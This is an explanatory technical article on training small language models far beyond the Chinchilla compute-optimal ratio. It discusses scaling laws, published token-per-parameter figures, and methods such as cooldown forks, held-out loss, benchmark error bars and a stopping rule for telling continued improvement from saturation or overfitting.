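# Training small language models past the compute-optimal point: tests for overfitting and saturation, and their results

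## Why small models are trained past the compute-optimal point

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers train it by running a very large amount of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to improve its predictions. Small language models, which here means models with up to about ten billion parameters, can run on a single graphics card, and the smallest fit on a phone. Developers now routinely train them on far more text than the standard rule for allocating computing resources recommends. This practice is called overtraining, a term that describes how developers choose to use computation and does not imply that the model is harmed.

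### Basic terms

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Tokens per parameter, the number of training tokens processed divided by the number of parameters, is the usual measure of how long a model has trained for its size. The same text yields different token counts under different tokenizers (the software that cuts text into tokens), and tokens processed twice count twice, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models*. Researchers also often leave embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, out of the parameter count, which makes a large difference for small models. The model card of OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5 1B* (2026) lists 1.08 billion parameters with embeddings and 0.68 billion without.

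Loss measures prediction error. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one gives a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Held-out loss is the loss on text that the developers kept out of training.

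An epoch is one full pass over the training text. When developers have more text than the run will use, the run ends before completing an epoch, and the model sees no text twice except for duplicates in the collection. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that developers save partway through training.

The learning rate sets how far each adjustment moves the weights, and the schedule changes it during the run. A common schedule has a short warm-up, a long stretch at a high rate, and a cooldown in which the rate falls. The cooldown itself lowers the loss, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run usually has a higher loss than a model that finished its whole run, including the cooldown, at the same token count. Bilibili, the Chinese video company, published a checkpoint of its Index-1.9B model from just before the learning rate fell, and *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives research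 on training dynamics as the reason.

### The Chinchilla rule

The standard rule comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, who published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* in 2022. They asked how large a model should be, and how many tokens it should be trained on, given a fixed amount of computation. A training run takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out the adjustments to the parameters, takes about four. Doubling the size of the model therefore halves the number of tokens it can be trained on with the same amount of computation.

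"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. It used three methods to estimate how best to divide a compute budget between model size and training tokens. The most direct method trained models of several sizes at each of nine budgets and compared their final losses. At every budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models were too small for the budget and larger ones had seen too few tokens. The second method used the lower edge of all the training curves. The third fitted a formula for the loss, made up of a constant, a term that shrinks as model size grows and a term that shrinks as training tokens increase. All three gave close to the same result: a tenfold increase in budget should go into a model roughly three times larger, trained on roughly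 three times as many tokens. The best token count was 20.2 billion for a model with 1 billion parameters and 205 billion for one with 10 billion. These results gave the rule of thumb that the compute-optimal point is 20 tokens per parameter.

The team then tested the rule at full scale. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, about one token per parameter. With the same amount of computation, the team trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. On one collection of Wikipedia text, Chinchilla's perplexity was 7.16 and Gopher's was 7.75, a difference in loss of about 0.08.

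An earlier rule, published by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, favoured much larger models, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens for ten times the compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for runs of every length, and losses measured midway through a long schedule make short runs look worse than they are. Later work has mostly upheld the 2022 result. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with budget because the two shrinking terms of the formula fall at nearly the same rate.

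The compute-optimal rule compares models trained with the same amount of computation. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, or 2,000 per parameter, takes as much computation as training a 10-billion-parameter model on about 200 billion tokens, and the rule predicts that the larger model would reach a lower loss. It does not imply that the smaller model stops learning at 20 billion tokens or at any later point. The 2022 experiments could not settle whether it does, because they used at most roughly 100 tokens per parameter and no run completed a full epoch. The rule also leaves out the cost of running the finished model, although Hoffmann and colleagues noted that a smaller model is cheaper to use.

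### Cheaper to run

Running a model is called inference, and a popular model may process trillions of tokens over its lifetime. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, put that cost into the calculation. Inference needs only the forward pass, about two operations per parameter per token, so the total computation for a model's lifetime is

6 × N × D_train + 2 × N × D_inference

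where D_train is the number of training tokens and D_inference the number of tokens, both read and written, that the model will process in use. Hoffmann and colleagues had fixed the budget and minimised the loss. Sardana and colleagues turned the problem round: they fixed the loss that the developer wants and looked for the N and D_train that reach it with the least total computation. The problem has no neat algebraic solution once inference is in it, so they solved it numerically.

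Their main example is a developer who plans a compute-optimal model of 13 billion parameters and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens in use. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer, until it matches the larger one's loss, saves 1.7 × 10²² operations, or 17% of the total. By the formula, processing 2 trillion tokens takes about 5.2 × 10²² operations on the 13B model and 2.8 × 10²² on the 7B model, a saving of 2.4 × 10²². Training the 7B model must therefore take about 0.7 × 10²² more operations than training the 13B model, which is less than a third of the saving in use.

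The size of the effect depends on how much the model will be used. If it will process far fewer tokens in use than in training, the Chinchilla split remains close to the best. To match the quality of a compute-optimal 7B model over 100 billion tokens of use, the best choice is only slightly smaller, with 6 billion parameters and 1.18 times the training text. To match a compute-optimal 30B model over 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice has 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the training text, which saves 28%.

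The argument assumes that the developer can forecast demand before training starts, and that the smaller model can reach the larger one's loss. Sardana and colleagues calculated the smaller model's loss with the 2022 formula, well outside the range of ratios on which Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted it. Sardana and colleagues also assumed that two models with the same loss are equally good and equally popular, though they conceded that a smaller model may attract more use because it responds faster.

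When a model runs on a user's own device, the developer pays nothing for inference, but the device's memory limits the model's size. Once a model reaches that limit, training it on more text is one of the few ways left to use extra computation. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives on-device use as the reason for choosing 3 billion parameters for SmolLM3, its open model. The company had earlier concluded from its work on the code model StarCoder2 that smaller models trained for longer might be more valuable than one large model.

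### Many answers to one question

Sardana and colleagues took a model's total use as given and assumed it would be the same for small and large models. Developers now often generate many answers to the same question and look for a correct one, which is called repeated sampling and is a form of test-time scaling. With the same amount of compute, a small model can make more attempts than a large one. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites evidence that, on a fixed inference budget, smaller models that generate more tokens can beat larger models that generate fewer. It also notes that studies of total compute for training and inference had so far minimised loss and had not accounted for repeated sampling.

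*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, April 2026) measures success by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent answers is right. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The paper sets separate compute budgets for training, 6 × N × D, and for inference, 2 × N × k per token served, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With a fixed inference budget, a model half the size gets twice as many attempts.

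Roberts and colleagues tested an inference budget of 2 billion operations, which allows 27 attempts by a model of 37 million parameters or one by a model of 901 million. Suppose the small model succeeds on 5% of attempts at a certain question. Its chance of at least one success in 27 is about 75%, so the large model would need a 75% success rate on its single attempt to match it. The gain is smaller on real benchmarks, because questions differ in difficulty and using the average success rate in this calculation overstates the result. Roberts and colleagues therefore modelled the spread of success rates across questions. They also made a second forecast from the loss, and in both forecasts the optimal amount of training data was far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

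Tests of the forecasts used 85 existing checkpoints and 21 new ones trained in the overtrained range, with sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters. At the same training and inference budgets, the best overtrained model beat the best Chinchilla-style model on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model scored 49.9% and a 455-million-parameter model 27.3%. The training budget implies that the smaller model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and the larger one on about 21.

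Some of the other wins mean little in practice, such as 0.14% against 0.07% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The largest model in the study had under a billion parameters, so the forecasts for larger models are extrapolations. Pass@k counts a question as solved if any of the k answers is right, which helps a user only if there is a way to identify the right one, such as a test suite for code. The advantage remained after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task), but the best amount of overtraining was somewhat lower, which is consistent with other evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

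### How far developers go

Developers were already training models well past the compute-optimal point before the argument from repeated sampling appeared. The ratios below are published token counts divided by model size. The figures for Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 are as reported by van Duijn and colleagues, and those for its Llama 3.2 1B are as reported in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025). The SmolLM3 count is from Hugging Face's model card. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a study of training on a single graphics card, reports the count for SmolLM2-135M, a much smaller Hugging Face model. Zhao et al. (2026) state in *MobileLLM-R1* that their model was trained on 11.7% as many tokens as the 36 trillion used for Alibaba's Qwen3, or about 4.2 trillion. The 2026 Index report gives 2.8 trillion for Index-1.9B. Angarano, Bertolotti and colleagues report the count for Domyn-Small,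 a model from the company Domyn, in *Domyn-Small*.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | about 290 |
| Domyn-Small | 10 billion | 9 trillion | about 900 |
| Index-1.9B | 1.9 billion, without embeddings | 2.8 trillion | about 1,470 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,900 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 3 billion | 11.2 trillion | about 3,700 |
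| MobileLLM-R1-950M | 0.95 billion | 4.2 trillion | about 4,400 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.23 billion | up to 9 trillion | up to 7,300 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.135 billion | 2 trillion | about 14,800 |

These figures are training tokens per parameter, which are easy to confuse with multiples of the recommended ratio. Roberts and colleagues say Llama 2 7B was trained at about 290 times the recommended ratio, but it was trained on about 290 tokens per parameter, which is about 14 times the recommended 20.

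The table omits MiniCPM5-1B because OpenBMB's model card gives no token total for pretraining, the main phase of training on general text. The card does list 400 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, a later phase. That alone is about 370 tokens per parameter, or 18 times the Chinchilla figure.

The pattern in the table also appears in a larger sample. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) collected the parameter and token counts of 257 base models (models before fine-tuning). Conventional models had a median of about 6,800 training tokens per parameter below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 between 10 and 100 billion. The ratio falls with size partly because developers often train every model in a family on much the same text, so the smallest has the highest ratio. If Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest of its family,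 was trained on all 36 trillion of the family's tokens, it reached 60,000 per parameter.

Extra training tokens bring diminishing returns. *L20-Edu-135M* compares three models of about 135 million parameters by their average score on six tasks. The study's own model, trained on 13 billion tokens, scored 0.415. SmolLM-135M scored 0.477 with 600 billion tokens, and SmolLM2-135M scored 0.492 with 2 trillion, a gain of 0.077 over the study's model with about 150 times as many tokens. The models also differ in data and training method, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of longer training.

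### Four outcomes of a long run

None of these ratios shows whether a particular model was still learning when its run ended. A long run can end in one of four ways, which differ in how the training loss and held-out loss change.

| Outcome | Loss on training text | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| Still improving | falling | falling |
| Saturation | level | level |
| Overfitting | falling | rising |
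| Late degradation | rising | rising |

Overtraining is different from overfitting, though writers often confuse the two. An overfitted model has learned details of its training text that do not carry over to other text from the same source, and this normally shows only when the model has been trained on the same text more than once. Every batch is new during the first epoch, so Hoffmann and colleagues could treat the training loss in their runs as an unbiased estimate of the loss on unseen text. A model can be a hundred times past the compute-optimal point and still be in its first epoch, with no repeated text to overfit. Late degradation is a different failure, in which the model gets worse even on the text it is training on. Its likely causes are in the training process, such as a learning rate that is too high for the late stage of the run.

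Saturation and slow improvement are hard to tell apart at high token-to-parameter ratios, because each further drop in loss takes many times more tokens than the one before. A loss curve that looks flat over the last tenth of a run may still be falling with every doubling of the training text.

Papers use "saturation" in two senses. Sardana and colleagues use it for a plateau, where more tokens bring no improvement, and they found none in 47 models with up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Other papers use it for a rise in the loss late in training, which is more clearly called "late degradation". After a plateau, the extra computation is wasted but the final checkpoint is as good as any other on the plateau, whereas after late degradation an earlier checkpoint is better.

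## How to test a long training run for overfitting and saturation

The loss on training text and the loss on unseen text distinguish the four outcomes, but both can mislead. The training text may contain copies of the supposedly unseen documents, and a falling learning rate can make a model seem to be learning from new text after it has stopped.

### Choosing the unseen text

The most direct test is to measure the model's loss on text from the training mixture that the developer set aside before the run and keeps fixed. *Gemstones* (McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2025) reports this test for 22 models of 50 million to 2 billion parameters, each trained on 350 billion tokens and tested on the same 100 million held-out tokens. A sample of that size gives a precise estimate. If it held 100,000 documents whose average losses had a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the overall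 average would be about 0.5 / √100,000, or 0.0016.

Web collections contain many copies of the same page, and a held-out document with a copy in the training text partly tests the model's memory. For *Pythia* (2023), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues trained a suite of open models, half of them on a deduplicated version of the Pile, a large collection of English text. They found copies with MinHashLSH, which breaks each document into short overlapping pieces and estimates what share of the pieces two documents have in common. They treated documents as copies if this share was above 0.87. Deduplication shrank the Pile from at least 300 billion tokens to about 207 billion, so roughly a third of it was extra copies, and a random sample held out from the original would have included many documents that were also in the training text. Removing copies within the training text does not solve this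 problem, because the developer also has to compare the held-out documents with the training documents.

Measuring the loss on text from other sources shows whether the model is improving in general or only on its training mixture. McLeish and colleagues trained on Dolma and also measured the loss of their larger models on three other web collections, FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. The losses differed between collections, but the models ranked in the same order on each. One held-out collection may therefore be enough to compare models on ordinary web text. The result does not cover code, mathematics or other languages, because all four collections are web text. If the loss keeps falling on the training mixture but rises on other sources, the model is specialising, which is a different problem from overfitting and calls for a change in the mixture.

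Test text written after the developer collected the training data is the least likely to contain copies of it, because only quotations from older text can overlap. But topics and writing habits change, so the model's loss on newer text may be higher for reasons unrelated to the length of training. Only the change in loss from one checkpoint to the next is informative.

Benchmarks need a separate check because their questions and answers circulate on the web and may end up in the training text. The risk is greater in long training runs, since a larger body of text is more likely to include the test. The usual method is to search the training text for long sequences of words from each question, then score the questions with matches separately from those without. If late gains appear only on the questions with matches, the model has probably memorised the answers.

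### What the training loss shows

During the first epoch, the training loss estimates the loss on unseen text, because the software records the loss on each new batch before using that batch to update the weights. The loss on a single batch is noisy, so Hoffmann and colleagues smoothed the curve by averaging over neighbouring steps. The smoothed curve lags slightly because the average includes batches from when the weights were a little worse.

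Training loss stops being a reliable measure of performance on unseen text once the training text repeats. On the second pass, the model has already trained on each document, so the training loss drops below the loss on unseen text, and the gap partly reflects memorization. Biderman and colleagues trained their deduplicated models on 300 billion tokens, about one and a half passes through the 207 billion available. They recommend comparing checkpoints from shortly before and shortly after the second pass began, and they found no sign in their own comparison that the second pass lowered benchmark scores.

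The number of passes can also differ between parts of the mixture. Developers often repeat sources they value, as in the Pile, so a model may be on its third pass through an encyclopedia while still on its first through the web pages. Separate loss curves for each source would show the effects of this difference, which a single average can hide.

A more direct test of memorisation is to measure the loss at every checkpoint on both the held-out text and a fixed sample of training text from early in the run. A growing gap between the two losses means that the model is memorising its training text, but it is overfitting only if the held-out loss also rises. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that large models memorise some passages word for word during the first pass through the data. A model can do this while its predictions on new text continue to improve.

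### When to evaluate

Loss falls quickly at the start of a run and slowly at the end, and Pythia's checkpoint schedule suits both parts. Biderman and colleagues saved 154 checkpoints: one before the first step, one after each of steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one after every 1,000 steps until the run ended at step 143,000. Each step processed about 2.1 million tokens, so the later checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart.

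Saving checkpoints at regular intervals puts many of them in the part of the run where saturation or late degradation would appear. About half of Pythia's regular checkpoints fall in the last doubling of the token count, after step 71,500. Evaluating every checkpoint takes a lot of compute. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues retrained five of the smaller Pythia sizes with nine new random seeds each, and ran benchmarks on only 27 of the 154 checkpoints. They used every checkpoint up to step 1,000, then one every 10,000 steps from step 3,000. Eight of the 27 are still in the last doubling.

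The results should be plotted with the logarithm of the token count on the horizontal axis, so that every doubling has the same width. In the formula Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, the part of the loss that depends on the token count D is proportional to D^−0.28. Each doubling removes about 18% of that part, but the last tenth of a run removes only about 3%, which is hard to see on a linear axis.

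### Why checkpoints from the middle of a run mislead

For years most developers used a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate climbs quickly to its peak and then falls along half a cosine wave, typically to 10% of the peak. Halfway through the run, the rate is still about 55% of the peak, so a checkpoint taken then has a higher loss than a run scheduled to end there. Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, confirmed this in small models, finding that the best model at each token count they checked was the one whose schedule ended there.

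This bias makes saturation harder to detect. The halfway loss is too high but the final loss is not, so the improvement over the last doubling of training looks larger than it is. Part of the measured improvement comes from the falling learning rate and would have appeared even if the model had learned nothing from the extra text.

Continuing a finished cosine run does not solve the problem either. Hägele and colleagues explain that the final learning rate is too low for much more progress, and that raising it again causes loss spikes from which the model recovers slowly. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) notes that extending a run changes the schedule that the developer would have chosen at the start.

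### Cooldown forks

Hägele and colleagues recommend a schedule that avoids this, which others call warmup-stable-decay. The main run, or trunk, stays at a constant high learning rate. To estimate a finished model's loss at a given token count, the developer copies a checkpoint from slightly earlier, trains the copy briefly while lowering the rate towards zero, and measures its loss. This copy is called a cooldown fork. The trunk then continues from the original checkpoint at the same high rate.

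*Survey of Optimizers* explains the drop in loss by analogy with a river valley. At a high learning rate, the weights move along the valley floor but also bounce between its steep walls. Lowering the rate damps the bouncing, so the weights settle on the floor. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) supports this explanation mathematically for a simpler class of problems. Its upper bound on the error with a constant rate contains logarithmic terms that a cooldown removes.

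Hägele and colleagues tested whether a fork can replace a full run. A 210-million-parameter model with a cooldown over the last 20% of steps matched the final loss of the best cosine schedule almost exactly at several run lengths. Cooldowns longer than about 20% brought little further benefit. In a run of 20 billion tokens, a cooldown over the last 5% was nearly enough to match cosine. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had an average benchmark score of 46.26 with a cosine schedule and 46.20 with a constant rate and a linear cooldown. Only some benchmark scores jumped when the cooldown began, so developers should measure benchmark scores on forks as well as loss.

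Bryant and Liu used forks to study repeated text. They trained small models, from 344,000 to 28.8 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories. These were their settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Trunk | constant learning rate of 0.0003 after a warm-up of 500 steps |
| Batch | 64 sequences of 256 tokens, or 16,384 tokens per step |
| Trunk length | 50 million to 2.5 billion tokens, depending on the amount of unique text |
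| Forks | 10 per trunk, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale |
| Cooldown | square-root decay over the last 20% of each fork's total tokens |
| Held-out text | a fixed set of 2,000 stories |

Under these settings, a fork ending at 250 million tokens leaves the trunk at 200 million and cools down over the next 50 million. The 30 trunks produced 300 final losses. Bryant and Liu did not use the trunk checkpoints as measurements, because losses from before and after the cooldown are not comparable.

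Forks take less compute than separate runs. If ten forks cover a hundredfold range of token counts, the trunk and forks together take about 1.3 times as much training as the longest run alone, while ten separate runs to the same token counts would take about 2.5 times as much as that run. A developer checking only the end of a run can use fewer, shorter forks, for example at a quarter, a half and the whole of the token count.

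Comparing the trunk with the forks shows why the trunk's loss has stopped falling. If it has levelled off but each new fork ends at a lower loss than the one before, the model is still learning and the high learning rate is hiding the progress. If the forks' final losses have levelled off too, the model is saturated. If the trunk's loss rises while the forks keep improving, the learning rate is probably too high for that stage of training, but the model itself is not yet worse.

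Cooling down checkpoints can change the conclusions researchers draw. McLeish and colleagues saved checkpoints every 10 billion tokens up to 100 billion, then cooled each one down while training it on 10% more tokens. They then estimated how fast model size should grow with the compute budget. One fitting method gave an exponent of 0.50 from the original checkpoints and 0.60 from the cooled ones. A second method gave 0.70 from both.

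Forks have limits too. *Survey of Optimizers* points out that the best peak learning rate may depend on the planned length of the run, so a trunk whose rate suits 100 billion tokens may do badly at 10 trillion. The longest run that Hägele and colleagues reported was 460 billion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model, or 460 tokens per parameter, and they warn that extremely long training can be less stable. Forks must also use the same mixture of text as the trunk, because a fork that switches to higher-quality text during the cooldown, as some developers do, measures the combined effect of the cooldown and the new text.

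Outsiders studying published models often cannot fork a run, because continuing it properly requires the optimizer's internal state as well as the weights. They can instead average the weights of several neighbouring checkpoints. In experiments by Hägele and colleagues, averaging lowered the loss of a run with a constant learning rate, but not as far as a proper cooldown did. On a run with a cosine schedule, the averaged checkpoints came close to the losses of shorter runs that had finished their schedules. However, the best averages covered at most 256 million tokens of training, and Pythia's published checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart.

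### How much noise to expect

Benchmark scores are much noisier than the loss on a large held-out sample, because a benchmark has only hundreds or thousands of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample of all those the benchmark could have asked. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of the score is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

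where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. The 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. A model that answers 60% of 1,000 questions correctly has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so its interval runs from 57% to 63%.

A developer can detect smaller differences between two checkpoints by testing them on the same questions and comparing their answers to each one. For each question, the developer subtracts the earlier checkpoint's mark from the later one's, which gives 1, 0 or −1. The standard error of the average difference is √(Var(d) / n), where Var(d) is the variance of these differences and n is the number of questions. Questions that both checkpoints get right, or both get wrong, add almost nothing to the variance.

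In an invented example, an earlier checkpoint answers 62% of 2,000 questions correctly and a later one answers 60% of the same questions correctly. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 points, so the 2-point drop could easily be chance. Comparing the answers question by question gives a more precise estimate. If the later checkpoint got 100 questions wrong that the earlier one got right, and 60 right that the earlier one got wrong, the variance of the differences is 160 / 2,000 − 0.02², or about 0.08, and the standard error is √(0.08 / 2,000), or 0.63 points. The 95% interval for the change runs from −3.2 to −0.8 points, so the later checkpoint is very probably worse at questions of this kind.

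Published results rarely include the answers to each question. For results without them, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb based on comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models: on most benchmarks, the paired standard error of the difference is close to the standard error of a single score. At 60% on 1,000 questions, a gap of less than about 3 points between two models is therefore probably noise. Checkpoints from the same run tend to agree more than unrelated models do, so the rule usually overestimates the noise between them.

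The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Reading tests often include several questions about the same passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will miss several of them. Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error on DROP, a reading test, about three times as large. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does both the paired and the grouped calculations.

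Scores move up and down between neighbouring checkpoints, so even a reliable difference between two checkpoints does not prove that the model is getting worse. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that the accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models on ARC Challenge, a harder set than ARC-Easy, varied by 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints. They also trained ten models with different starting weights and ten with the training text in different orders. The benchmarks that varied most between the late checkpoints of one run also varied most between runs. The spread of scores over a run's last checkpoints is therefore a guide to which benchmarks can be trusted to show a late change, without training more models.

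Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints reduces this noise. Sida Wang compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. Comparing single checkpoints question by question gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each question's result over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance.

In *MaP*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) averaged the weights of recent checkpoints for evaluation, while training continued from the unaveraged weights. They measured the trend in scores with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of checkpoints and counts how often the later one scores higher. It is 1 if the later checkpoint always scores higher and near 0 if the scores rise and fall without a trend. For their 1-billion-parameter model on HumanEval, a programming test, the correlation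 was 0.13 for single checkpoints and 0.71 for averages of five. Someone who saw only the single checkpoints might have concluded that the model had stopped learning to program. A test for saturation should compute the correlation over only the last doubling of tokens, because the rapid early gains would otherwise dominate it.

Some benchmarks are too noisy to use for this purpose. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the Allen Institute for AI's open model, measured each benchmark's noise over the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier 13-billion-parameter model. It then replaced samples of 1,000 questions with the full test sets where available, and dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models tended to swing between giving the more common answer and the less common one. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports similar checks on SmolLM3's checkpoints with Portuguese benchmarks. Only three, all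 based on Brazilian exams, had both a usable level of noise and a steady upward trend. A flat curve on one of the others would be weak evidence of saturation.

Repeating a training run with a different random seed captures all the randomness in training, but it takes too much compute for large models. Van der Wal and colleagues did this for models of 14 million to 410 million parameters. Of the 50 runs, only two had final scores far from others of the same size, and both had sudden spikes in the loss. The drop in accuracy they observed partway through training in the smaller models was therefore not due to one unusual seed. Models that differed only in their seed had similar overall scores but agreed only moderately on individual answers, so paired comparisons between seeds are less precise than those between neighbouring checkpoints of one run.

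Loss also varies between runs. Bryant and Liu examined older experiments on repeated text in which some settings had been run several times. The repeats typically differed by 0.027 in loss, but in three of the 18 settings the difference was between 0.17 and 0.36. So a loss that is 0.02 higher in a longer run than in a separate shorter run is weak evidence that the extra training did harm. The same difference between two forks of one trunk is stronger evidence, because the forks share most of their training.

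### Reading the curves

The table below is for measurements taken on a cooldown fork or a finished run. "Training text" means a fixed sample the model has already trained on. The fine-tuning scores come from giving each fork the same further training.

| Outcome | Loss on training text | Held-out loss | Benchmark scores | Score after fine-tuning | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still improving | falling | falling | rising, or too noisy to tell | usually rising | continue if the gain is worth the cost |
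| Saturation | level | level | level | usually level | stop |
| Overfitting | falling | rising | level, then falling | uncertain | return to the fork with the lowest held-out loss, or add new text |
| Late degradation | rising | rising | falling | usually falling | return to an earlier checkpoint and lower the learning rate |

The outcome of the test depends on the two losses, and the benchmark scores help to confirm it. If the held-out loss is falling but one benchmark score is declining, the decline is more likely due to noise, a leaked test or a change in the mixture of text than to overfitting. A decline on several clean benchmarks deserves more attention, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text and can keep falling while the model gets worse at a particular skill.

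Scores after fine-tuning can disagree with all the other measurements. A longer-trained model may have a lower held-out loss and still end up worse after fine-tuning. Such a run counts as still improving, but an earlier checkpoint may be the better starting point if the developer plans to release a fine-tuned model. To measure this kind of disagreement, Wang, Tian and colleagues use the pairwise ranking reversal rate, the share of pairs of models that swap places after fine-tuning. A rate of 0 means the order is unchanged, and 0.5 means the scores before fine-tuning are no help in predicting the order afterwards. A fair test also tunes the learning rate separately for each checkpoint, because the best value for one may be too high for another.

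Researchers who fit formulas often record the lowest held-out loss reached so far, which is the value Bryant and Liu's formula predicts. This value is useful for predicting the best model a developer could get by stopping at the right time, but it can never rise, so a plot of it shows overfitting and late degradation as a plateau. A plot used for diagnosis should show the loss of each fork.

### A stopping rule

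A practical rule compares the held-out loss of two forks, one at the current token count T and one at half of it. The gain over the last doubling is

g = L(T/2) − L(T)

where L is the held-out loss after cooldown. The developer also needs the standard error of g, written s, and the smallest gain that would justify doubling the tokens again, written m. The interval from g − 2s to g + 2s then leads to one of four decisions:

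- If the whole interval is above m, continue.
- If the whole interval is below m but not below zero, stop. Any remaining improvement is too small to pay for.
- If the whole interval is below zero, the model has become worse. Return to the earlier fork, and use the loss on the training text to tell overfitting from late degradation.
- If the interval includes m, measure again with more held-out text or with forks from neighbouring checkpoints.

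The standard error s should include both the sampling error of the held-out text and the variation between forks. Starting several forks from neighbouring checkpoints gives an estimate of that variation.

Suppose a 1-billion-parameter model has cooled-down losses of 2.500 at 250 billion tokens, 2.440 at 500 billion and 2.390 at 1 trillion. The gain from the last doubling is 0.050. If s is 0.004 and m is 0.020, the interval runs from 0.042 to 0.058 and the developer continues. If the loss at 1 trillion had been 2.432, the gain would have been 0.008, with an interval from 0 to 0.016, and the developer would stop.

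The rule uses the gain from the last doubling, but the next doubling normally brings a smaller gain. With three forks, the developer can estimate how much smaller. In the first example the gains were 0.060 and then 0.050, a ratio of 0.83, so the next gain should be about 0.042. That ratio is close to the 0.82 that the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues implies for a model whose loss is still falling normally. In the second example the ratio was 0.13, far below the formula's value. A low ratio is a better sign of saturation than a small gain, because gains become small late in any long run.

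The value of m depends on what else the developer could do with the computation. Training the 1-billion-parameter model on another trillion tokens would take as much computation as training a compute-optimal model of about 7 billion parameters from scratch. If the larger model would be usable, m should be high, but if memory limits rule it out, even a small gain may be worth having.

The developer should choose m and the token counts for these decisions before the run starts. With 95% intervals, about one comparison in twenty will show a change where there is none, so a developer who tests at every checkpoint and stops at the first bad result will probably stop too early.

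## What scaling formulas predict for a model of fixed size

The stopping rule requires losses from a run already under way. A scaling formula, which researchers fit to many finished runs with different model sizes and training lengths, can be used before a run starts. For a model of fixed size, it predicts how quickly the gains from further training shrink and how low the loss can go.

### The formula and the loss floor

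The most widely used formula is the one Hoffmann and colleagues fitted as the third of their methods:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are the parameter and token counts, as before. The other five symbols are constants fitted to training runs. The 2022 paper gives E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word in a text can't always be predicted with certainty. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited size, the gap between the perfect predictor and the best possible model with N parameters. Each doubling of N shrinks this term by 21%. B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training. After one pass through D tokens, in a finite number of steps, the model's weights are not yet the best possible for its size.

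More training changes only the last term, B/D^β. As D grows, this term approaches zero and the loss approaches E + A/N^α, the floor for a model with N parameters. The loss keeps falling without reaching this floor, so the formula has no point at which learning stops.

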